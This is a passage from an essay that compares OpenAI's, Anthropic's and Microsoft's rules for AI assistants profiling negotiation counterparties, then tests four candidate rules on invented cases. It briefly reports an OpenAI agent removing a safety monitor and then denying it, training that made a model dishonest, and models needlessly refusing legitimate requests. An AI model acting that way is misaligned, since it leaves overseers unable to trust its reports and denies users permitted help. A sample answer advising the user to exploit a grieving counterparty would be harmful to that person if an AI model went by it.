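The practical effect may be small. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. However, when OpenAI explains what root rules are for, it now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its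 AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

The most relevant addition to OpenAI's Model Spec concerns context, meaning what a model knows from memories, earlier conversations, files and tools. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), published by KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, reports that a model should not use context "merely because it is available". The model should also keep what the user told it separate from what it inferred, and if the user asks how it used context, it should answer fully and correctly.

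OpenAI also requires "contextual integrity", the term from Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In its example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues. The secret there is the user's own, but the same principle would keep the manager's treatment out of a letter that the assistant writes for the employee to the personnel department. It wouldn't clearly stop the assistant from recommending a Thursday meeting, because the assistant could use what it knows about the treatment without mentioning it. Nissenbaum's five parameters don't cover use either.

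The duty to explain might protect the counterparty better. If the assistant advised the purchasing employee to raise the penalty clause late on Thursday, he could ask why, and it would have to mention the obituary it had found. This works only if he thinks to ask and the model answers truthfully. Constantin reports that an OpenAI agent took out a safety monitor and later denied it, which the company made public a week before it released the new Spec.

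The new Spec also tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly, as Mowshowitz notes. An agent that isn't allowed to look up the buyer's home address therefore shouldn't ask another agent to do it. It is less clear whether a chatbot that refuses to give an address may then name a people-search site, as Gemini did when Sherman asked.

When a user is about to do something unwise, OpenAI wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. Its example is an angry email that the user might regret. In the pay talk, the assistant could warn the employee that her manager may guess why she chose Thursday and stop trusting her. This would protect the manager too, but only because his interests happen to coincide with hers. The purchasing employee has much less to regret because they will never see the sales director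 again.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic describes how Claude should behave in a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz says the constitution emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec consists of rules of action. A considerate person doesn't need a rule about how to treat widows, so Anthropic's approach could work better for tactics that nobody thought to list. But a counterparty can't easily predict what a model of good character will refuse, while she can read in the Model Spec that OpenAI's models shouldn't give out her home address.

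Anthropic's rules for customers are more specific, and two mention profiles or dossiers directly. One forbids combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale, licensing or disclosure to others, if the people profiled haven't agreed and the work furthers a use the policy prohibits. The purchasing employee doesn't break this rule, because he isn't selling his profile of the sales director. A vendor such as Humantic AI does sell profiles, but it would break the rule only if the profiles also served a prohibited use.

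The second rule forbids compiling a dossier on someone in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Anthropic's example is doxxing, which suggests that it means something more serious than a seller using the broken-down van to get an extra $800 for a car, although one could call that harm because it would leave the buyer worse off.

Several other rules apply whatever the user's purpose is, and they could restrict ordinary negotiators more:

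- Customers may not score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent. A landlord who wants a rating of how far he can trust a tenant would have to inform her. An agreeableness score for the sales director might also count.
- They may not track a person without consent by monitoring her online activities, even through "analysis of previously collected data". On a broad reading, this covers an assistant that goes through ten years of the sales director's posts. On a narrower one, monitoring means more than a single search. Anthropic exempts journalism and analysis that people have agreed to, among other things, but doesn't mention preparing for a negotiation.
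- They may not build or support techniques for inferring people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU's ban applies only to biometric data at work or in education, and Anthropic's rule has neither limit. Read literally, it would stop the employee from asking Claude whether her manager's e-mail sounds irritated, which she could ask any colleague. Anthropic probably had emotion-recognition software in mind.

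The policy also forbids collecting or misusing private information, and gives health data as an example. The employee didn't collect anything, because her manager told her about his treatment. Exploiting that information to get a pay rise might still be misuse, but Anthropic doesn't define the word.

Anthropic also forbids deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals, including because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The wording resembles one of the AI Act's bans, but Anthropic's rule doesn't require significant harm, and the word "including" means it could cover other weaknesses, such as grief. The rule's examples are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection, so it is unclear whether a cruelly timed meeting about penalty clauses would count.

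Breaking privacy law also breaches the policy. If a European purchasing company was legally required to tell the sales director about its research and didn't, it could be fined and lose its access to Claude.

Anthropic's rules give more protection to the weaker party when the stronger one makes a decision about housing or pay. A qualified person must review Claude's recommendation, and the person it concerns must be told that AI played a part. If the manager asked Claude whether to give the employee a rise, he would have to tell her he had used AI, but she wouldn't have to tell him if she asked Claude how to approach him. The rule has a large gap because it doesn't cover research or analysis that stops short of the final recommendation. The manager could ask for a summary of the employee's situation and then make the decision himself, without telling her he had used Claude.

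Anthropic makes users responsible for whatever their agents do through browsers and connected systems. If the purchasing employee tells an agent to prepare him for Thursday's meeting and it finds the obituary on its own, he is responsible for a search he didn't request. If the agent wrote to the sales director directly, it would probably have to tell her that it was an AI, but the disclosure rule wouldn't require it to reveal what it had read about her.

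### Microsoft's rules

Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* requires customers to give the notices and get the consents that the law requires for processing data, including data about third parties. It also forbids using the services in any way that can harm individuals, organisations or society. Taken literally, this ban would rule out driving a hard bargain that costs a supplier money, so it gives an honest customer little guidance.

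Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, an older set of rules for one product, was clearer. It barred ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without valid consent. Under that rule, the purchasing employee could have looked up the sales director before a meeting, but could not have set up an alert for everything she posts, a standard feature of LinkedIn's sales tool.

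Microsoft is also working on a behaviour document for its own models and released a draft for public consultation in September 2026 (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The 37-page draft focuses on keeping humans in control of very capable AI and will guide models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

### The supplier talks and the pay talk

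The table shows how OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, on their most natural reading, apply to eight requests. The OpenAI column uses the 2025 rules because under the new Spec, a model should also weigh the effect on the counterparty when it finds no clear rule.

| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's Usage Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier talks: her authority to sign and past deals | Allowed | Allowed |
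| Supplier talks: her personality type, from public posts | No clear rule | Unclear, may count as scoring |
| Supplier talks: an alert whenever she posts | No clear rule | Forbidden without her consent |
| Supplier talks: how to use her grief to get better terms | Against a red line, but no specific instruction | Arguably forbidden |
| Pay talk: the date of the pay round | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay talk: a summary of her notes on the manager | Allowed | Allowed |
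| Pay talk: a diagnosis inferred from her notes | Probably forbidden | Arguably forbidden |
| Pay talk: a meeting when treatment has tired him | No clear rule | Unclear, may count as misuse |

The rules are clearest about facts that somebody could look up. They give the least guidance when the assistant advises the user based on what she has told it, as it usually does in the pay talk. Unfair advice could do lasting damage between colleagues, who arguably owe each other more restraint than business rivals do.

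Some rules that aren't about privacy may help the manager indirectly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user complains that he hates a colleague who types slowly. The assistant should sympathise without mocking the colleague, though a user can override this default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Under the October version, models shouldn't say what they think people want to hear. A model that followed these rules would ask the employee what her manager had done before accepting that he was out to get her.

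### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges in both versions of the Spec that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it. A model can fail by revealing information it should keep private or by refusing questions it should answer. A test that counts only privacy failures is misleading, because a model that refuses every question about a named person would get a perfect score.

Futurism tested whether chatbots would disclose people's home addresses, and Grok gave correct current addresses for 10 of 33 people. The other chatbots the reporters tried refused, but small tests can't show that a model is safe. A chatbot that refused 33 times in a row might still answer up to about 9% of such requests.

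Direct questions are also the easiest profiling requests for a model to recognise. In Chen and colleagues' study, a standing instruction against profiling private individuals had almost no effect on models that worked inside an agent and received the job in small steps. An instruction in a prompt may have less effect than training, and newer models could do better. But people increasingly use assistants as agents, and a test that uses only direct questions wouldn't detect this failure.

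The same study gives some evidence of needless refusal. Gemini's research mode refused to profile any of the academics, all of whom had consented, while the same model refused only 3% of the time inside the agent. Neither result is good by the standard of OpenAI's Acme example, under which an assistant should decline to find an academic's home address but still summarise her published career. Because the same model behaved so differently in two products, a counterparty can't learn much from a company's written rules about how well a particular product will protect her.

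A better test would use pairs of requests about the same person, as OpenAI does with the mayor's two phone numbers. For the sales director, one request could be about whether she has authority to sign a contract of a given size, and the other about whether she is behind on her mortgage. A model would pass only if it answered the first and declined the second. If it handled each kind correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would pass 81% of the pairs. A model that always refused or always answered would pass none.

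Even this test would miss an assistant that never mentions the mortgage but advises the user to wait until the end of the month. To catch that, a tester could make the same request twice, once with the mortgage in the search results and once without it, and check whether the advice changes.

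## Four answers tested on the same cases

An assistant could follow one of four rules when a user asks about a named person. Under a *refusal rule*, it gives general strategy and doesn't profile private people. Under an *advocate's rule*, it helps the user in any way the law allows, as a hired lawyer or investigator might. A *purpose rule* limits the profile to facts that bear on the matter at hand. A *mirror rule* allows only what the user would accept from the counterparty's assistant, or what she could show the counterparty.

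### Loyalty to the user and duties to others

The choice between these rules depends largely on how loyal an assistant should be to its user. Much of the recent work on loyalty is about companies that betray their users. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and pays $450 because the agent's developer has a deal with that seller. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, proposes making developers legally responsible for acting in users' best interests on the tasks users delegate.

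Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, because their products invite people to rely on them. Counterparties haven't relied on the assistant, so the argument doesn't extend these duties to them. But Lange deliberately considers only developers and users, and doesn't suggest that a loyal assistant may treat other people however it likes.

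In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin calls companies that operate AI "information fiduciaries" with special duties to their users. A *fiduciary* must put another person's interests first, as a trustee does. Balkin adds a duty to the public: companies may not use their advantage in information and computing power to make others bear the harm from what they do. He compares such harm to pollution. The comparison is weak for one car buyer who overpays by $800, but it becomes more convincing if an assistant does this to buyers in thousands of sales.

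Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the information fiduciary proposal shaped academic debate but never took hold in law. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes the critics Lina Khan and David Pozen, who thought the proposal could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms.

Gabriel and Keeling's chapter in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accounts for the counterparty more clearly, by describing alignment as a relationship between the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, for instance by letting its user dominate other people. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal". They accept some favouritism, since people expect a personal assistant to take their side, but they think other people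 have rights, including to privacy, that an assistant should respect and not simply weigh against the user's gain. They would have society decide through a fair process how much favouritism is too much, so their account doesn't settle whether the seller may learn about the buyer's van.

### Refusing to profile private people

Gemini's research mode came close to following the refusal rule when it declined to profile any of the academics in Chen and colleagues' study. The argument for the rule is a reconstruction:

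1. Much of the advice that helps negotiators doesn't depend on who the counterparty is.
2. Profiles of private people are least reliable about what negotiators most want to know, such as character and money.
3. An assistant can't reliably tell an ordinary request from a stalker's or a fraudster's.
4. The assistant should therefore give general strategy and decline to research or describe a named private person.

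The main objection is that the rule withholds harmless facts from people who need them. A tenant couldn't ask whether a tribunal had ruled against her landlord, for example.

Caution about strangers can also turn into a refusal to help the user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 language models as agents that represented one person while talking to another. In one example, a seller's agent is supposed to keep her lowest price for a car secret, but tells the buyer. Nine models were fairly good at keeping secrets while still following their users' legitimate instructions. Three others rarely leaked secrets, but turned down legitimate requests in about two thirds of conversations. Telling these three to treat the other side as an adversarial stranger didn't help, and often made them worse. Li works for Pine AI, which sells such agents, and none of the tests was about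 profiling. But a model that already refuses too much could easily apply a ban on profiling too widely.

A defender of the refusal rule could reply that the assistant can still tell the tenant which public register lists tribunal rulings and how to search it. That is enough if there is one register and her landlord has an unusual name. If she has to search several registers and distinguish between three men with the same name, the rule leaves her with work that an assistant could do well. The third premise is a good reason to withhold home addresses, but a much weaker one to withhold rulings.

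### Serving the user within the law

The advocate's rule has more support in print:

1. People may pursue their own interests in a negotiation and get help in doing so.
2. The counterparty can get the same help, and the law protects him from serious wrongs.
3. An assistant that holds back for his sake gives the user less than she asked for, often without her knowing.
4. The assistant should therefore use any lawful information and any lawful tactic that serves her.

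Riedl and Desai would train agents to be loyal to the user except when an action breaks the law. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* says agents should put the consumer's interests "above all others". *Loyal Agents* (2026) tests a prompt that makes an agent consider what the user wants, whether other people's information is biased, and which of the user's secrets to protect. The prompt doesn't cover what the agent owes anyone else. *Law-Following AI* (2025) focuses on the legal limit and warns that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them.

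Applying this work to profiling requires some inference, because Riedl and Desai write about online shopping. They also want agents to disclose whom they represent, so they don't support complete secrecy towards the other side.

Real lawyers have limits beyond the ordinary law. Under Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons*, a lawyer puts the client's interests before other people's but may not disregard those people's rights. If the other side sends her a document by mistake, she has to tell them. She also may not use a tactic whose only real aim is to embarrass someone, slow things down or make trouble. For example, the comment on North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons* (2006) forbids lawyers to bring up irrelevant matters to degrade a witness.

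This rule probably wouldn't protect the sales director in the supplier talks, because a purchasing employee who exploits her grief is trying to get a lower price, not just to upset her. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others* states that "aggressive but lawful advocacy is permissible".

British investigators can sign up to a stricter standard. The *UK GDPR Code of Conduct for Investigative & Litigation Support Services* (Imossi, 2024) requires members to show that they had no reasonable, less intrusive way to achieve their purpose. An assistant that behaved like these investigators would often ask the user to try a less intrusive approach first.

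The comparison with lawyers also leaves out the safeguards that make a lawyer's one-sidedness tolerable. In court, the other side usually has a lawyer too, a judge hears both, and a lawyer who breaks the rules can lose her licence. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, point out that fiduciary duties and accountability let people trust human agents they can't supervise closely. Software can't be fined or imprisoned. The car buyer may have no adviser, no judge hears his side, and European law gives him almost no rights against a private seller. The second premise is therefore weakest in his case.

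Supporters of the advocate's rule could answer that lawmakers should fix gaps in the law, and that AI companies shouldn't fill them with their own morals at users' expense. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent told to buy a record player for under $500. It finds two identical ones and picks the more expensive one because that shop opposes cruelty to animals. They consider this disloyal even though the user stayed within her budget. By the same reasoning, an assistant that won't look for the buyer's troubles may be disloyal to the seller, who could lose $800.

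But the user in the shopping example loses money she already had, while the seller loses only a chance to charge more because of someone's emergency. A company can also deal with the secrecy by telling users in advance what its assistant won't look for.

Training a model to pursue its user's interests more aggressively may also make it less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. One company's experience with one training method doesn't prove that honesty must conflict with negotiating skill and resistance to scams.

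### Limiting the profile by purpose

Gabriel and Keeling's view of rights supports the first premise of the purpose rule, and data protection law contains much of the rest. The complete argument is a reconstruction:

1. People have a claim to privacy that somebody else's gain doesn't automatically outweigh.
2. The user has a good claim to know about anything that affects what she will receive or the risk she is taking.
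3. Sensitive traits and personal weaknesses seldom affect either of these, and they are easy to exploit.
4. The assistant should therefore collect only facts that bear on the matter, leave out sensitive traits and weaknesses, and delete the profile when the matter is over.

The second premise limits the seller to facts that change what she gets for her car. She may ask about the buyer's record of bounced payments but not about the van, even though the van affects how much he would pay. This answers the possible objection that almost anything bears on a negotiation.

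The same fact can pass or fail depending on what the user wants. If a tenant is trying to recover her deposit, her landlord's debts matter because he may be unable to pay her. If she is negotiating a lower rent, the same debts are mostly a way to pressure him. The assistant has to know her aim, and she might lie about it.

An outsider could still check whether the assistant kept to the aim the user gave. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the law should judge AI by objective standards, because AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. For profiles, the test would be whether a careful adviser would have needed a given fact to answer the user's request. An auditor could work that out from the request and the list of searches.

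The assistant has little reason to keep its profile of the sales director, even if the purchasing employee deals with her every year. He can keep his contracts and his own notes, and the assistant can look up her current authority to sign in a few minutes.

### Accepting only what works both ways

The mirror rule is also a reconstruction. Its closest support is Gabriel and Keeling's hope for principles that people with different viewpoints could all accept. It also draws on the golden rule and Strudler's test for manipulation.

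1. Most people will at some time be the user and at other times the counterparty.
2. A fair rule is one that people could accept in either position.
3. If a tactic would fail once the counterparty knew about it, it probably doesn't give her a good reason to agree.
4. The assistant should therefore do only what the user would accept from the counterparty's assistant, or what she could show the counterparty.

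The conclusion's two tests can give different answers. Asking what the user would accept from the other side puts no limit on his assistant if he doesn't care about his own privacy. For example, a landlord with 50 flats might happily let his tenants read about his health, since they could do little with the information. Asking what the user could show the counterparty is too strict, because every negotiator has something to hide, such as the worst price she would take.

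A defender could repair both halves of the rule. The assistant would consider what people in general would accept if they didn't know whether they would be the landlord or the tenant. The user would have to be able to show the facts collected about the counterparty and the reasons for each tactic, but she could keep her own limits private. These changes make the rule fairer but harder to apply, because the assistant has to estimate what most people would accept instead of just asking the user. There is little evidence about what research people would accept before a negotiation.

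### The four cases

The table uses the strict form of the refusal rule and the repaired form of the mirror rule. The advocate's column assumes that local law allows everything listed there.

| Case | Refusal rule | Advocate's rule | Purpose rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car sale | Market prices and her own limit | Also the van, and a guess at the most he would pay | Whether he is a dealer and can pay | The same, plus an offer of a quick handover |
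| Supplier talks | How to prepare for any supplier | Past deals, personality, self-doubt, grief | Authority to sign, past deals, end of the quarter | The same, plus how she likes to receive offers |
| Pay talk | How to ask any manager for a rise | Also when treatment tires him | Budget, pay round, earlier decisions | The same, while avoiding treatment days |
| Tenancy dispute | Her rights, and where to find rulings | Rulings, plus any debts or family quarrels that give leverage | Rulings, ownership, and his ability to repay her | The same |
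| Tenancy dispute, reversed | How to agree a payment plan | Rent record, plus the fundraising page | Rent record and proof of what she can pay | Probably the same, but less clearly |

In the car sale, only the advocate's rule lets the seller use the van to hold out for more money. The mirror rule lets her offer to hand the car over on Saturday. She doesn't need to know about the van to do that, because the buyer has already messaged her twice to ask whether he could have the car this week.

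The advocate's rule leads to different results in different countries. A European company would probably break the law by using the sales director's bereavement to time a meeting, so a law-abiding assistant would have to leave it out. An American company might be free to use it. Her grief is equally private in both places, which suggests the law alone is a poor guide to what an assistant owes her.

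The pay talk shows a fault in the purpose rule. If the assistant has to ignore the manager's treatment, it might accidentally suggest a Thursday meeting. The mirror rule avoids this, since the employee could tell the manager that she chose another day so that he wouldn't be tired. The purpose rule needs an exception for sensitive facts that the user already knows and wants to use for the counterparty's benefit.

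The reversed tenancy dispute is harder because the tenant's illness is sensitive but relevant to her promise to pay in spring. The purpose rule excludes the fundraising page because the landlord can ask her for proof of what she can pay. If she refuses, the rule makes him decide with less information than he could easily get, and he may lose money.

The mirror rule gives the landlord less clear guidance. He could tell the tenant, "I read about your treatment and I doubt you'll be back by spring." That would be unkind, but it might lead to a more realistic plan, so he could defend his reasoning to her. But people who might one day be ill would probably not want landlords to read pages written for donors. The purpose rule seems better here because it lets the landlord protect his money without guessing how her cancer will develop.

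### Four sample answers for the supplier talks

Suppose Daniel Osei buys cardboard boxes for an American furniture maker. On Thursday he will negotiate a $400,000 contract with Marta Lindgren, the sales director of a packaging firm, and he asks an assistant how to handle her. Both people and both companies are invented.

Under the refusal rule, the assistant might write:

> I don't research private individuals, so this advice would suit any supplier. I suggest getting two other quotes before Thursday and deciding the most you would pay per box. You could also ask what would make the contract easier for them to deliver. If they want a longer contract or fixed delivery days, you could offer that in exchange for a lower price.

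Under the advocate's rule:

> Lindgren can sign contracts of up to $500,000 herself, and her quarter ends on Friday. Wait until late on Thursday to make your offer. She once joked at a conference that she never trusts her own figures, so act surprised at her costs. Her husband died in January. Leave the penalty clause until the end, when she'll be tired.

Under the purpose rule:

> Lindgren can sign contracts of up to $500,000 herself. She agreed two similar contracts last year, both with fixed prices. Her quarter ends on Friday, so I suggest offering to sign by then if she takes 4% off. I haven't looked into her private life, and I'll delete this research when the talks end.

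Under the mirror rule:

> Lindgren told a trade magazine that she prefers short written offers, so I suggest sending her one page on Wednesday and saying why it's short. You could offer to sign before her quarter ends on Friday if she takes 4% off. I wouldn't tell her your own limit. She could read everything else in this note, and her assistant could prepare a similar one about you.

The refusal answer contains much useful advice, including trading concessions, which AI negotiators in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment often neglected. But it leaves out Lindgren's authority to sign and her deadline. If knowing the deadline gets Osei the 4% discount, it saves his company $16,000, and he can use that knowledge without deceiving or exploiting anyone.

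The advocate's answer contains the most information, though some of it may be worthless. The assistant diagnosed self-doubt from a joke, and it can't know how tired Lindgren will be on Thursday. If she notices what Osei is doing, he may lose the discount that an open offer could have got him.

### When the user fears violence

Suppose the car seller turns down the buyer's first offer, and the buyer replies that he knows where she lives. She asks the assistant whether he is dangerous.

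Under any of the rules, the assistant can suggest that she report the threat, sell to someone else, or at least meet him in a busy place with a friend. The strict refusal rule allows nothing more, but the advocate's rule would also let the assistant look for convictions, court orders and his address. Under the purpose rule, a record of violence is relevant because it affects the risk she takes by meeting him, but his address isn't. The law on criminal records varies by country. Imossi's code forbids investigators to keep a comprehensive register of convictions, which fits the purpose rule's requirement that the assistant delete what it finds.

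The mirror rule gives a confusing result. Most people would accept that a stranger might check them for a history of violence before meeting them alone. But showing a violent man the results could put the seller in more danger, so the rule has to let her show them to someone neutral instead, such as a police officer.

She learns very little from a clean search. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 buyers are violent and that the assistant can find a record for 5 of those 20. If it finds nothing about this buyer, the chance that he is violent falls only from 2% to about 1.5%, before counting the threat he has made. If it does find something, the record may belong to another man with the same name. Meeting in a public place protects her whatever the search finds.

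The user may also be the violent one. A man looking for a former partner could claim that he is afraid of her and needs to know where she lives. Imossi's code covers a similar problem where violence isn't a concern. An investigator may trace someone who is owed money from a will, but shouldn't give the client the findings unless the person traced agrees.

An assistant could separate the two steps in much the same way. It could help a frightened user avoid someone, recognise a threat or get a court order, without telling her where that person is. This would sometimes fail an honest user, such as one who needs an address for court papers. She could get help from the police, a lawyer or a support organisation, which can check her story better than an assistant can.

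### When the counterparty is a public figure

The refusal rule covers only private people, so it offers no guidance if the landlord is also a city councillor. His tenant has good reason to look up how he votes on housing inspections and whether he has declared the flats he owns. Voters have an interest in both, and she may need to know whether he could influence the officials who handle her complaint. Holding office doesn't make his son's arrest any more relevant to her deposit.

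The purpose rule is fairly easy to apply to this case, because holding office makes more facts about a person relevant, but not all of them. OpenAI's example of the mayor's two phone numbers relies on a similar distinction.

Fame can affect a private deal too. If a well-known actress comes to buy the used car, the seller may know she is rich. The advocate's rule would let the assistant suggest a higher price. The purpose rule wouldn't, because her wealth doesn't change what the car is worth or what the seller receives for it. The mirror rule is less reliable here, since most users will never be famous and can easily say they wouldn't mind the same treatment.

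An assistant may know about the actress's divorce from its training data, without searching. A rule that restricts only searches would therefore protect famous people less than unknown ones. To protect them equally, the rule would also have to restrict which facts an assistant uses in its advice.

Many counterparties are public in only one part of their lives. Lindgren has chosen to speak publicly about packaging, so Osei can use her conference talks and interviews to understand her views on it. Giving those talks and interviews didn't make her marriage a public matter. A tenant whose argument with her landlord spreads online may not have chosen any publicity, even if millions of people have seen the video.
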